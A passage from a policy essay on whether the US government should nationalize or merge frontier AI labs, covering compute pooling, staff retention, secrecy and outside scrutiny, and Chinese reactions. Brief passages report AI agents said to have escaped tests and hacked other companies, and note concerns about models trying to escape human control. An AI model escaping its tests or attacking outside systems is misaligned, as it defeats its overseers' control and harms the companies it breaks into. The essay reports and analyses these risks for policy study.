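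Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of research, so 2.5 times as much would raise it by 58 percent. Under Gan's formula, work that would take the leader 18 months alone would take about 13 months with the pooled chips, or a little over 16 if the project made no progress for the first six months.

| Assumption | Time gained with no reorganization | Time gained after losing six months |
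|---|---|---|
| The leader's own compute would grow 2.5-fold a year | 12 months | 6 months |
| The leader's own compute would grow fourfold a year | 8 months | 2 months |
| Diminishing returns, as in Gan | 5 months | 2 months |

The six-month delay is a guess, and on Gan's assumptions a nine-month standstill would cancel the gain. A real reorganization would probably slow research rather than stop it, but the slowdown could last for years.

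The estimate also leaves out customers. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute to serve users, according to Epoch AI. A state project that cut off the public could move those serving chips to research and gain about two-thirds more research compute, but it would have to replace the lost revenue. Dean Ball pointed out in June that labs earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison 2026).

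The labs' chips also would not all be interchangeable. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and engineers would need time to adapt one lab's software to another lab's hardware. A government can pool the labs' chips only once, and after that the project would grow only as fast as it could buy new ones. That would depend on whether Congress was willing to spend on the scale of the Apollo program.

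### Going faster in order to pause

A faster American project could make the race with China less intense. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a country with a longer lead is better able to slow down later, when AI is passing from human level to superintelligence and safety work is most valuable.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If a merger added six months to a seven-month lead, the project could pause for a year and resume a month ahead. Without the merger, the same pause would leave it five months behind.

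This works only if the project does pause. If its managers use the extra speed to stay as far ahead as possible, the merger just brings dangerous systems six months sooner. It also works only if China neither speeds up in response nor steals the weights. Hadshar and Davidson think one project would be harder to steal from than several, but that China would try harder to steal from it.

They also warn that officials who merged the labs to beat China might find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead than they would otherwise have had. Those officials would have asked Congress for money by arguing that every month counted, and would then have to explain why the country could wait a year. When Truman decided whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, he asked only whether the Russians could build one, and a discussion about pausing AI might go the same way. Officials who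 had taken over the labs to prevent a catastrophe would find a pause easier to defend.

### Seizing only one lab

Stopping only the leading lab delays the American frontier by at most about that lab's lead over the second-place lab, as in the example of labs A and B.

Leading AI models are now overtaken within months. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's list of top models shows that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on March 31, 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it on April 16. Shutting down Google DeepMind that April would have delayed progress at the frontier by about two weeks.

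The index may understate a lead, because it covers only publicly known models and a lab can be further ahead in private. A lead can also grow. Globaia reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If only one lab's AI were speeding up its research, closing that lab would stop it from building a much longer lead. This is the strongest argument for seizing a single lab, but it weakens quickly if competitors are only a few months from having similar tools.

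Gan's model accounts for how competitors react. When one of three equal labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 percent of their compute to 35 percent. By Gan's formula, that delays them by only about two months, from 18 months to 20. The one lab's restraint reduces risk by 27 percent as much as binding all three would. Unlike lab B, the competitors in the model cannot take over the stopped lab's researchers and chip orders.

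A halt has to cover every lab near the frontier. Suppose the second American lab is two months behind the leader, the third is five months behind, and the best Chinese lab is seven months behind. Stopping only the leader delays the world's frontier by two months, and stopping the top two delays it by five. Stopping all three American labs delays it by seven months, after which the Chinese lab is in front.

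Instead of seizing all three, the government could require every developer to get permission before training a significantly more capable model, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest for a world with several projects. This rule would also cover companies founded after it took effect, such as one started by researchers who had just left the seized lab.

### Can the government keep the staff?

A seizure could slow a project because researchers can resign, and much of what they know is not written down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, former lab engineer jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove safeguards from a model. At first, people work shorter hours and write more cautious memos, and the new version takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four senior researchers resign within a month. Their teams have to reorganize, which delays work unrelated to the government's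 order. Investors and customers grow nervous, and the company eventually falls behind the frontier under government control.

jhallard invented the scenario and chose an uncooperative lab to make the point, but some of its premises are well founded. Researchers in California can move freely to a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete agreements, and many of the most important researchers are already rich. Meta offered top researchers tens of millions of dollars and had still not caught up when jhallard was writing, so even high pay may not be enough to reassemble a good team. But if the government had merged all the American labs, researchers who left would have no domestic competitor to join. They would have to go abroad, start something smaller or stop working on frontier AI.

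Pay would be a problem if the staff became civil servants. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments lack technical talent partly because companies can pay so much more, and that closing the gap would take a long time (openparliament.ca). But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a single project under direct government control would not require literal nationalization, so staff could stay on company contracts, as DuPont's engineers did in the Manhattan Project.

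Security rules would be harder to avoid. Classified work requires clearances, which would divide a lab into people who can discuss the main project and people who cannot. Many researchers hold visas or dual citizenship, and jhallard thinks putting their right to work in doubt might do more damage than seizing property. If a state project were under a permanent version of the June order that kept Anthropic's foreign employees from its best models, it would have to lose many of its researchers or exempt people its security officers distrust. The government could grant those exemptions quickly if it wanted speed badly enough.

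All of this assumes that the lab needs its researchers, which AI may be making less true. jhallard argues that a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, while one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated research is more like an ordinary defense contractor. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

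A lab that uses AI heavily may still depend on its researchers. If agents do the routine work, each remaining researcher directs more of it, and losing one who chooses experiments well could slow the lab more than before. But if AI also takes over choosing experiments, most of the research ability will be in the weights and chips, which a government can seize. A takeover in 2024 would probably have slowed a lab badly, but one after labs had automated most of their research might slow it very little, and pooled compute would then matter more than lost staff.

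### The wider argument about state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argued in June 2026 that government ownership would stifle AI. He wrote that markets show which ideas work because many firms can try and fail, while officials choose which firms to back and then protect them. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares and became so protective of the airlines that its own chairman helped abolish it. The trade group NetChoice predicted that even government stakes in the labs would abruptly halt progress.

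The airline case is good evidence about consumer markets, where nobody knows in advance what people will want, but weaker evidence about a project with one technical goal and an almost unlimited budget. Another of Thierer's examples is more relevant to whether a takeover would halt a project. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with a similar stake in a lab might continue work that the owners would have ended.

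The economist Tyler Cowen bases his argument more on talent. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes his column as arguing that private firms built the strongest models even in China, where the state is far more powerful, and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. He concludes that nationalization would give competitors the lead. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he also wrote that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself".

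Supporters of public AI argue that the state has often driven innovation. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, quotes a Vanderbilt University proposal that makes this claim and cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on federal research programs. Lockwood finds the claim too broad and would like to see the full argument that government involvement would speed up AI. Federal funding of early research, which companies tend to neglect, differs from federal management of labs that already attract enormous private investment.

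The slowdown that Thierer and Cowen predict may not make advanced AI safer, though people who fear the technology might welcome it. Bureaucracy would slow safety research along with everything else, and delays at a state lab would not slow frontier AI development if a private or Chinese competitor overtook it.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want public labs that would deliberately move more slowly. If the two companies fail financially, the government would turn their research arms into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and those who wanted more could leave. The laboratories would stop pursuing AGI and limit training according to its cost and public benefit, instead of continuing the companies' "perpetually dueling training runs".

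That is a coherent plan for slower development, but it begins only after investors have abandoned the companies. Investors had not done so by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. If the companies collapsed, much of their training would stop without any government action, and a public laboratory would then be continuing work that investors had stopped funding.

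## What does secrecy do to outside scrutiny?

A government that seized an AI project would probably classify most of the work, partly to stop rivals from stealing it. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the project was running faster or slower than the labs it replaced, whether it was dangerous, or whether a halt that officials had announced was real. Pressure to stop a dangerous project often comes from people who know about the danger and have nothing to gain from the work, and secrecy reduces the number of such people.

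### How classification works

In 2009, President Obama set the rules for most government secrets in Executive Order 13526. The president, agency heads and officials they authorize may classify information if they expect its release to damage national security. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

A person who reads a classified document must have a clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. A biologist with a Top Secret clearance could not read an AI project's test results merely out of concern. The most sensitive work goes into special access programs, each with its own list of approved people, and officials sometimes hide even a program's existence.

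Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. This normally excludes a private lab's research. A takeover would allow officials to classify that research, even if the shareholders kept their shares, because the government would then control who could see it. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. But the officials who decide what to classify may be the ones who would be embarrassed, and people can't challenge the classification of a document they don't know exists.

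Congress made a stricter rule for atomic weapons in 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the law in 1954. The rule covers "restricted data", which is information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb material, and the use of that material to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it until the government releases it, even if no official ever classifies it. In principle, this "born secret" rule applies even to a private physicist's own ideas. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

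No born-secret law exists for AI, so officials who seized a lab would have to use the ordinary classification rules or ask Congress for new ones. A born-secret rule for AI would also cover universities and the seized lab's competitors. It would be hard to apply because developers train dangerous models and ordinary chatbots with many of the same methods.

### Who can look inside a lab today?

Private labs keep many secrets even without government control. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the outside world cannot see what happens inside them. In August 2026, however, the company gave evaluators from METR what it called "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

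A METR team studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

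Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions, and the report has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. A reader with only the public evidence therefore has good reason to be less sure than METR.

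Even so, METR could see how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI speedup was to a doubling, which no outsider could. Anthropic wrote in a public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A private version, which METR was allowed to read, put the central estimate only slightly below a twofold speedup and conceded that the true figure might be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

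All of this depended on the company's consent. For a smaller review in October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review.

Legislators have found it harder to get answers. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Both companies replied, but Representative Casar said neither gave all the information the members had asked for (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). On December 4, Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted METR report. White, the company's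 head of UK and Ireland, accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Byrne, replied that day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, letter with the same title).

An American committee could go further and subpoena the company, as Mowshowitz (2026) urged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lawsuits already force some disclosure. *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* (US Copyright Office, 2025) records that when authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, a federal court examined the company's internal library, built partly from pirated copies. Both sides asked to seal so many filings that the judge at first denied every pending request, then let them try again with narrower redactions (US District Court for the Northern District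 of California, *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*, 2026).

A classified takeover would change what each group could learn:

| Who examines the lab | How they do it now | After a classified takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | By agreement with the lab | Lose access unless the government clears them, and need its permission to publish |
| Courts | By ordering the lab to hand over documents | Lose part of their access, because the government can claim that evidence is a state secret |
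| Journalists | Through staff, leaks and court files | Lose most access, since sources would risk prison |
| Investors | Through company disclosures and board seats | Lose access if the government buys them out, and most of it if they stay |
| Competitors | By testing released models and hiring staff | Lose access to any model the project keeps for itself |
| Staff who leave | By speaking out, within the limits of their contracts | Keep their knowledge but lose most of their freedom to share it |

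The courts' weakness against secrecy claims dates from a case about a bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment. Three of the victims' widows sued, and the Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953. In 2000, a victim's daughter found the report, which contained little about the equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance. Courts still declined to reopen the case.

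Former staff would face a lifelong duty to submit their writing for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

The government could give METR's staff clearances and show them more than Anthropic did. But METR was free to tell the public that Anthropic had withheld evidence, and a cleared evaluator might not be. If the takeover were unclassified, a public laboratory of the kind Schneier and Sanders want could be easier to examine than today's labs, because anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not apply to private companies.

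### What the nuclear program hid

Secrecy endangered some of the Manhattan Project's workers. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in solution without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. Their superiors knew roughly how much uranium metal a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount was dangerous in water. The Army let Los Alamos physicists explain the danger only after Los Alamos insisted.

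Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how fast the body excretes it so that they could protect workers. The first patient, a construction worker named Ebb Cade who was recovering from a car accident, received 4.7 micrograms. A committee that President Clinton appointed in 1994 concluded that the patients had probably not consented to experiments that could not help them.

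On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the commission told Oak Ridge to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He gave no national security reason. He also wrote that the commission's general manager had prohibited further work of this kind, but three months later researchers in San Francisco injected another patient. Since the documents were secret, nobody outside the program could have noticed that the ban had failed. A secret halt to AI training could also fail without outsiders noticing.

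A newsletter reported the injections in 1976 and congressional staff described them in 1986, but they got little attention until November 1993, when Eileen Welsome of *The Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the patients by name. That was 46 years after the last injection. Haywood's memorandum became public the next year, and in 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of twelve people. Clinton's committee counted about 4,000 federally sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that were unlikely to cause harm.

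On the night of December 2, 1949, operators at the Hanford plant deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air so that the Air Force could practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants. They dissolved uranium fuel that had cooled for about 16 days, when they usually waited about three months for most of the iodine to decay. About 8,000 curies escaped, roughly twice the planned amount. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released about 15 to 20 curies of the same iodine.) The weather was worse than forecast, and the plume lingered over the surrounding area. Officials did not warn the residents, who learned of the release in 1986, when local activists and reporters got the Energy Department to publish 19,000 pages of records.

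Those records also show that Hanford's ordinary operations released more than 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine, mostly in the 1940s. The deliberate release was only about 1 percent of the total. A federally funded study that ended in 2002 found no link between estimated doses and thyroid disease among people who had grown up nearby, so the evidence that the releases caused harm is much weaker than the evidence that they were concealed. But much of the exposure came from milk from local cows, and families could have avoided that milk if they had known about the releases.

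Companies conceal dangers too. Tobacco companies did so for decades, but lawsuits eventually forced them to release millions of pages of their files. A plaintiff who sued over a classified project would first have to overcome a government claim that the evidence contains state secrets.

### Scrutiny from inside the government

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, but their staff need one. Committees can subpoena officials and documents, and Congress can refuse to fund a project. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". But for a few of the most secret military programs, the defense secretary may brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. Those legislators would have trouble judging a claim about AI safety if they could not discuss it with an expert. If officials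 defy a subpoena because the president claims executive privilege, the Justice Department does not normally prosecute them, and a lawsuit to enforce the subpoena can take years.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of torture by the CIA shows that a determined committee can find out a lot, but slowly. Its staff went through more than six million pages, and CIA employees improperly searched the computers the staff were using. The committee began in March 2009 and published a summary in December 2014, long after the interrogations had ended.

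A well-informed committee may not want to stop the project it oversees. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, had unusually strong rights to information. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, used his position to press Truman to build the hydrogen bomb.

Each large agency also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read almost all the agency's records and subpoena documents from contractors. Most inspectors general cannot compel testimony from people who have left the government, and none can order a project to stop. The defense secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress. A president can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump fired about seventeen in January 2025. In September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate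 them.

Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for weeks, until the dispute had become public. Someone who takes classified information to a newspaper can go to prison under the Espionage Act, and courts have not accepted a public-interest defense.

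The statute defines an "urgent concern" as a serious abuse, a violation of the law or a similar failing, and it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If a researcher on a state AI project believed that the next training run was too dangerous, but her managers had lawfully decided to accept the risk, officials could treat her complaint as a policy disagreement.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for researchers. A representative would argue a researcher's case so that she could stay anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the complaint rather than just record it. The law would protect anyone who spoke up in the reasonable belief that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. Technical teams would also have to report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever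 a model showed any of the dangerous abilities on a list.

Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which sends critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These measures, along with the internal auditors and review board that Hastings-Woodhouse also wants, would help with the problem Alsos exposed, that important news reached too few people. But the public would still depend on what the project's leaders chose to release.

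### The case for secrecy

A government that seized a model would have to keep other states from stealing its weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. Clearances and compartments reduce the number of people who could steal the weights and slow the spread of training methods. Rivals then take longer to catch up, so the project can pause for longer without losing its lead.

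Physicists began withholding results before the Army took over the bomb project. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists, relying partly on a faulty measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's paper would have helped them. But the lack of American papers on fission alerted a Soviet physicist to a secret program. Later, despite the Manhattan Project's far stricter rules, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

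The evidence of danger overlaps with the methods that officials would want to hide, so they could not simply publish one and keep the other secret. The internal data that METR studied included training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and a forecast for a future one, according to Mowshowitz, and a competitor would want all of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. If researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger, a small group with security clearances is more likely to make a mistake that nobody corrects.

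The US government already does some of its testing in secret. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order rules out using this voluntary scheme as the basis for a licensing requirement.

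Because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot check where the NSA sets the threshold or whether it applies the same standard to every company. Officials may share results with developers "as appropriate" and have no duty to publish them. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and a lab could train its model to pass it. Even before the order, secrecy had begun to extend to the list of participants. The Cairo Review notes that the Commerce Department posted a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined its own voluntary testing program, then took it down shortly afterward.

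The process also measures only hacking, so it would not detect a model that was rapidly improving its successors. If a lab kept such a model for its own use, there would be no release date from which to count the 30 days. To cover internal models, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) proposed in May, in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, that the president use the Defense Production Act to survey the labs every quarter about their most capable systems, including unreleased ones. Officials would learn much more about the labs, but the government could keep the answers confidential, so the public might learn nothing. The labs would remain privately owned, however, and evaluators, courts and reporters could go on examining them.

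## How would rival states read a seizure?

If the US government seized a leading AI lab, the Chinese government would probably hear about it within hours and would have to guess why. A seizure meant to stop the lab's work would begin with the same steps as one meant to turn the lab into a weapons program. In either case, guards would surround the data centers, outsiders would lose access to the models, and the researchers would stop publishing and stop answering colleagues abroad. Secrecy would prevent both Americans and the Chinese from checking on the project, and the Chinese would have more reason to assume the worst.

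### Telling defense from attack

Political scientists call this kind of problem a security dilemma, in which one state takes a defensive step and another sees it as a threat and responds. Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on his theory, explains that the dilemma can drive states with compatible basic goals into competition and even war.

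Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A line of forts alarms few neighbors because forts can't be used to invade. Warships are more worrying, but a rival can count them. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. The agreement made it harder for either country to attack the other, and both could verify it by counting ships and observing the islands.

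AI is much harder to count. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) points out that general-purpose models make it easy to turn civilian AI to military use, so a state's reasons for building a model are hard to read. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by getting access to a state's military and economic secrets. A halt has one advantage here, because inspectors don't have to tell civilian from military use if the chips are idle.

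Jervis also noticed that states look for behavior that a peaceful country would have no reason for. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Germany was arming for defense. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. A government that claimed to have halted a lab, but kept the chips, the weights and the best researchers under guard, would invite a similar question. It might honestly answer that it was studying the model's dangers and protecting it from thieves, but a lying government would give the same answer.

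Beijing's fear of a secret project would depend partly on what Chinese leaders think AI could do to their nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or block every missile. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its command systems off the internet, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. If Fearon is right, an American project would threaten China's survival less than many people suppose. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe and might strike first out of mistaken fear.

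### What the silence told Georgy Flerov

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, looked for new American papers on nuclear physics. He found none and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. That April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet nuclear program, according to The New York Review of Books.

Flerov was right about the United States, but the silence misled him about Germany. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that British, American and German physicists had all published nothing on fission for two years, and told Stalin that the Germans must be working on a bomb too. Germany was in fact giving up on a bomb, while the American program was about to become enormous. A Chinese analyst would have the same difficulty telling from an American lab's silence whether its project was expanding or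 winding down.

It is unclear whether the letter changed Soviet policy. Spies had already obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits such intelligence with awakening the Kremlin's interest. But Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that even these reports were a trick to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*.

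The early Soviet response was small. A decree of September 28, 1942, translated by the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, later had to plead with Beria for more support. Stalin made the bomb a top industrial priority only after Hiroshima, and on August 20, 1945, he set up a special committee to run the work, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

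In the Soviet case, suspicion led to a feasibility study, and only a demonstration led to a crash program. That is mildly reassuring for a government that wants to seize a lab and stop its work, since a halted lab would never stage a demonstration. But in 1942 the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and had few resources to spare for speculative physics. China today has a large AI industry, and Beijing would find a front-page seizure much harder to overlook than a gap in the journals.

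### A renunciation that Soviet officials doubted

A state can also publicly end a program and fail to convince its rival. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them but then greatly expanded its program, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization it founded in the early 1970s.

The best-known evidence that Soviet officials disbelieved Nixon comes from Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy director before he moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he recalled that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had only hidden their program better. Alibek is a good witness to what people inside the Soviet program believed, but he began his weapons career in 1975, after Soviet leaders had decided to expand it, so he is a poor witness to their reasons. His colleagues also had a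 professional interest in believing in an American threat, because it justified their work.

The United States may have encouraged the disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false stories of a secret American program. The stories' influence on Soviet leaders is uncertain.

The expansion has other explanations. Soviet biologists, led by the influential academician Yuri Ovchinnikov, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics, and weapons were a way to get it. Soviet leaders might also have believed Nixon and seen an opportunity to acquire a weapon that their rival had just given up. With AI, inspections could help if China would keep going because it doubted an American halt. But if China believed in the halt and wanted to take the lead, better proof would only make it more confident.

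The treaty had no inspection system, so Soviet doubts went untested for two decades. In December 1991, Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites. By his account, the disused buildings convinced him that the program had ended, but some of his superiors still wanted a report saying it had not. Inspections can change minds, but they are less likely to persuade officials whose budgets depend on the threat.

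### How Chinese analysts have read the American labs

To some Chinese observers, a seizure would confirm an existing belief that private AI labs are tied to the American state. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently described the company's abilities as an extension of American power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

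An essay in the Cairo Review reports a similar reading of the events of 2026 by Chinese analysts, who took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values overrule its own security claims once AI becomes strategically vital. The essay doesn't name or quote these analysts, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is or whether Chinese leaders share it. It also predicts, without reporting any actual reaction, that Beijing would see the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as more evidence that the labs are being absorbed into the American security state, and would see little of a safety dispute in it.

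In the essay's view, American analysts make the same mistake about China. They often treat Chinese labs as nationalized in all but name, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. Each government's controls then give the other a reason to add more. Comparisons to nuclear weapons make this worse. If Beijing assumes that American labs and the government work closely together, it may take a chief executive's comparison of AI to the atomic bomb as American policy. A president who used that comparison to justify a seizure would be even easier to misread.

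Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, partly because the United States and China do not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people tied to the United States had constructed almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. A classified takeover would introduce that secrecy on the American side and could help start the race its planners feared.

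### What Beijing could do

China could respond to a seizure by giving its own labs more chips and money, bringing them under tighter control, stealing the American model, sabotaging the American project, or opening talks. It could also do several of these at once.

If Beijing tightened control over its AI labs, it would probably stop short of seizing them, since it can already steer them in other ways. The Cairo Review lists several conditions that might lead Beijing to consider harsher measures. Perhaps the most important is evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Even then, Beijing could act through state-owned companies, which are building large computing centers. A blunt takeover would put the labs' staff, paying customers and ties to open research at risk. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of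 private firms in the economy.

An American seizure would be a single public event, whereas a Chinese one might be a series of private instructions to companies that kept their names and owners. American officials might therefore miss a Chinese decision to centralize AI development. They might also miss a Chinese decision to halt it, and restart their own project because they thought China was still going.

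Rival states would be tempted to steal the model because theft is cheap and deniable. In October 1944 Boris Merkulov, the head of Soviet state security, assured Beria in a letter marked urgent that his service was still gathering details of foreign uranium work (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*). A halt would make theft more rewarding in one respect, because the leading project's last model could stay near the frontier for much longer. A frontier model's weights normally lose value within months, when a better model appears. Theft might also be easier during the days of the takeover, while staff are leaving and new officials are arriving.

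An attack is less likely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the risk would be much higher if the other side's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government that seizes a lab for safety's sake could therefore raise the risk of attack when it explains why, because the obvious public justification would be that the lab was close to such an explosion.

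Talks would be the best response for both sides and probably the slowest. AI was on the agenda when the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Cairo Review expected any dialogue to yield narrow agreements at most, such as on reporting incidents and keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. American officials fear that cooperating on safety would give China technology, and Chinese officials fear that safety rules are meant to hold China back. Even a narrow channel would be valuable in the first days of a seizure, because Chinese officials could order a theft or a faster program long before diplomats agreed on a meeting.

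### Deterrence by sabotage

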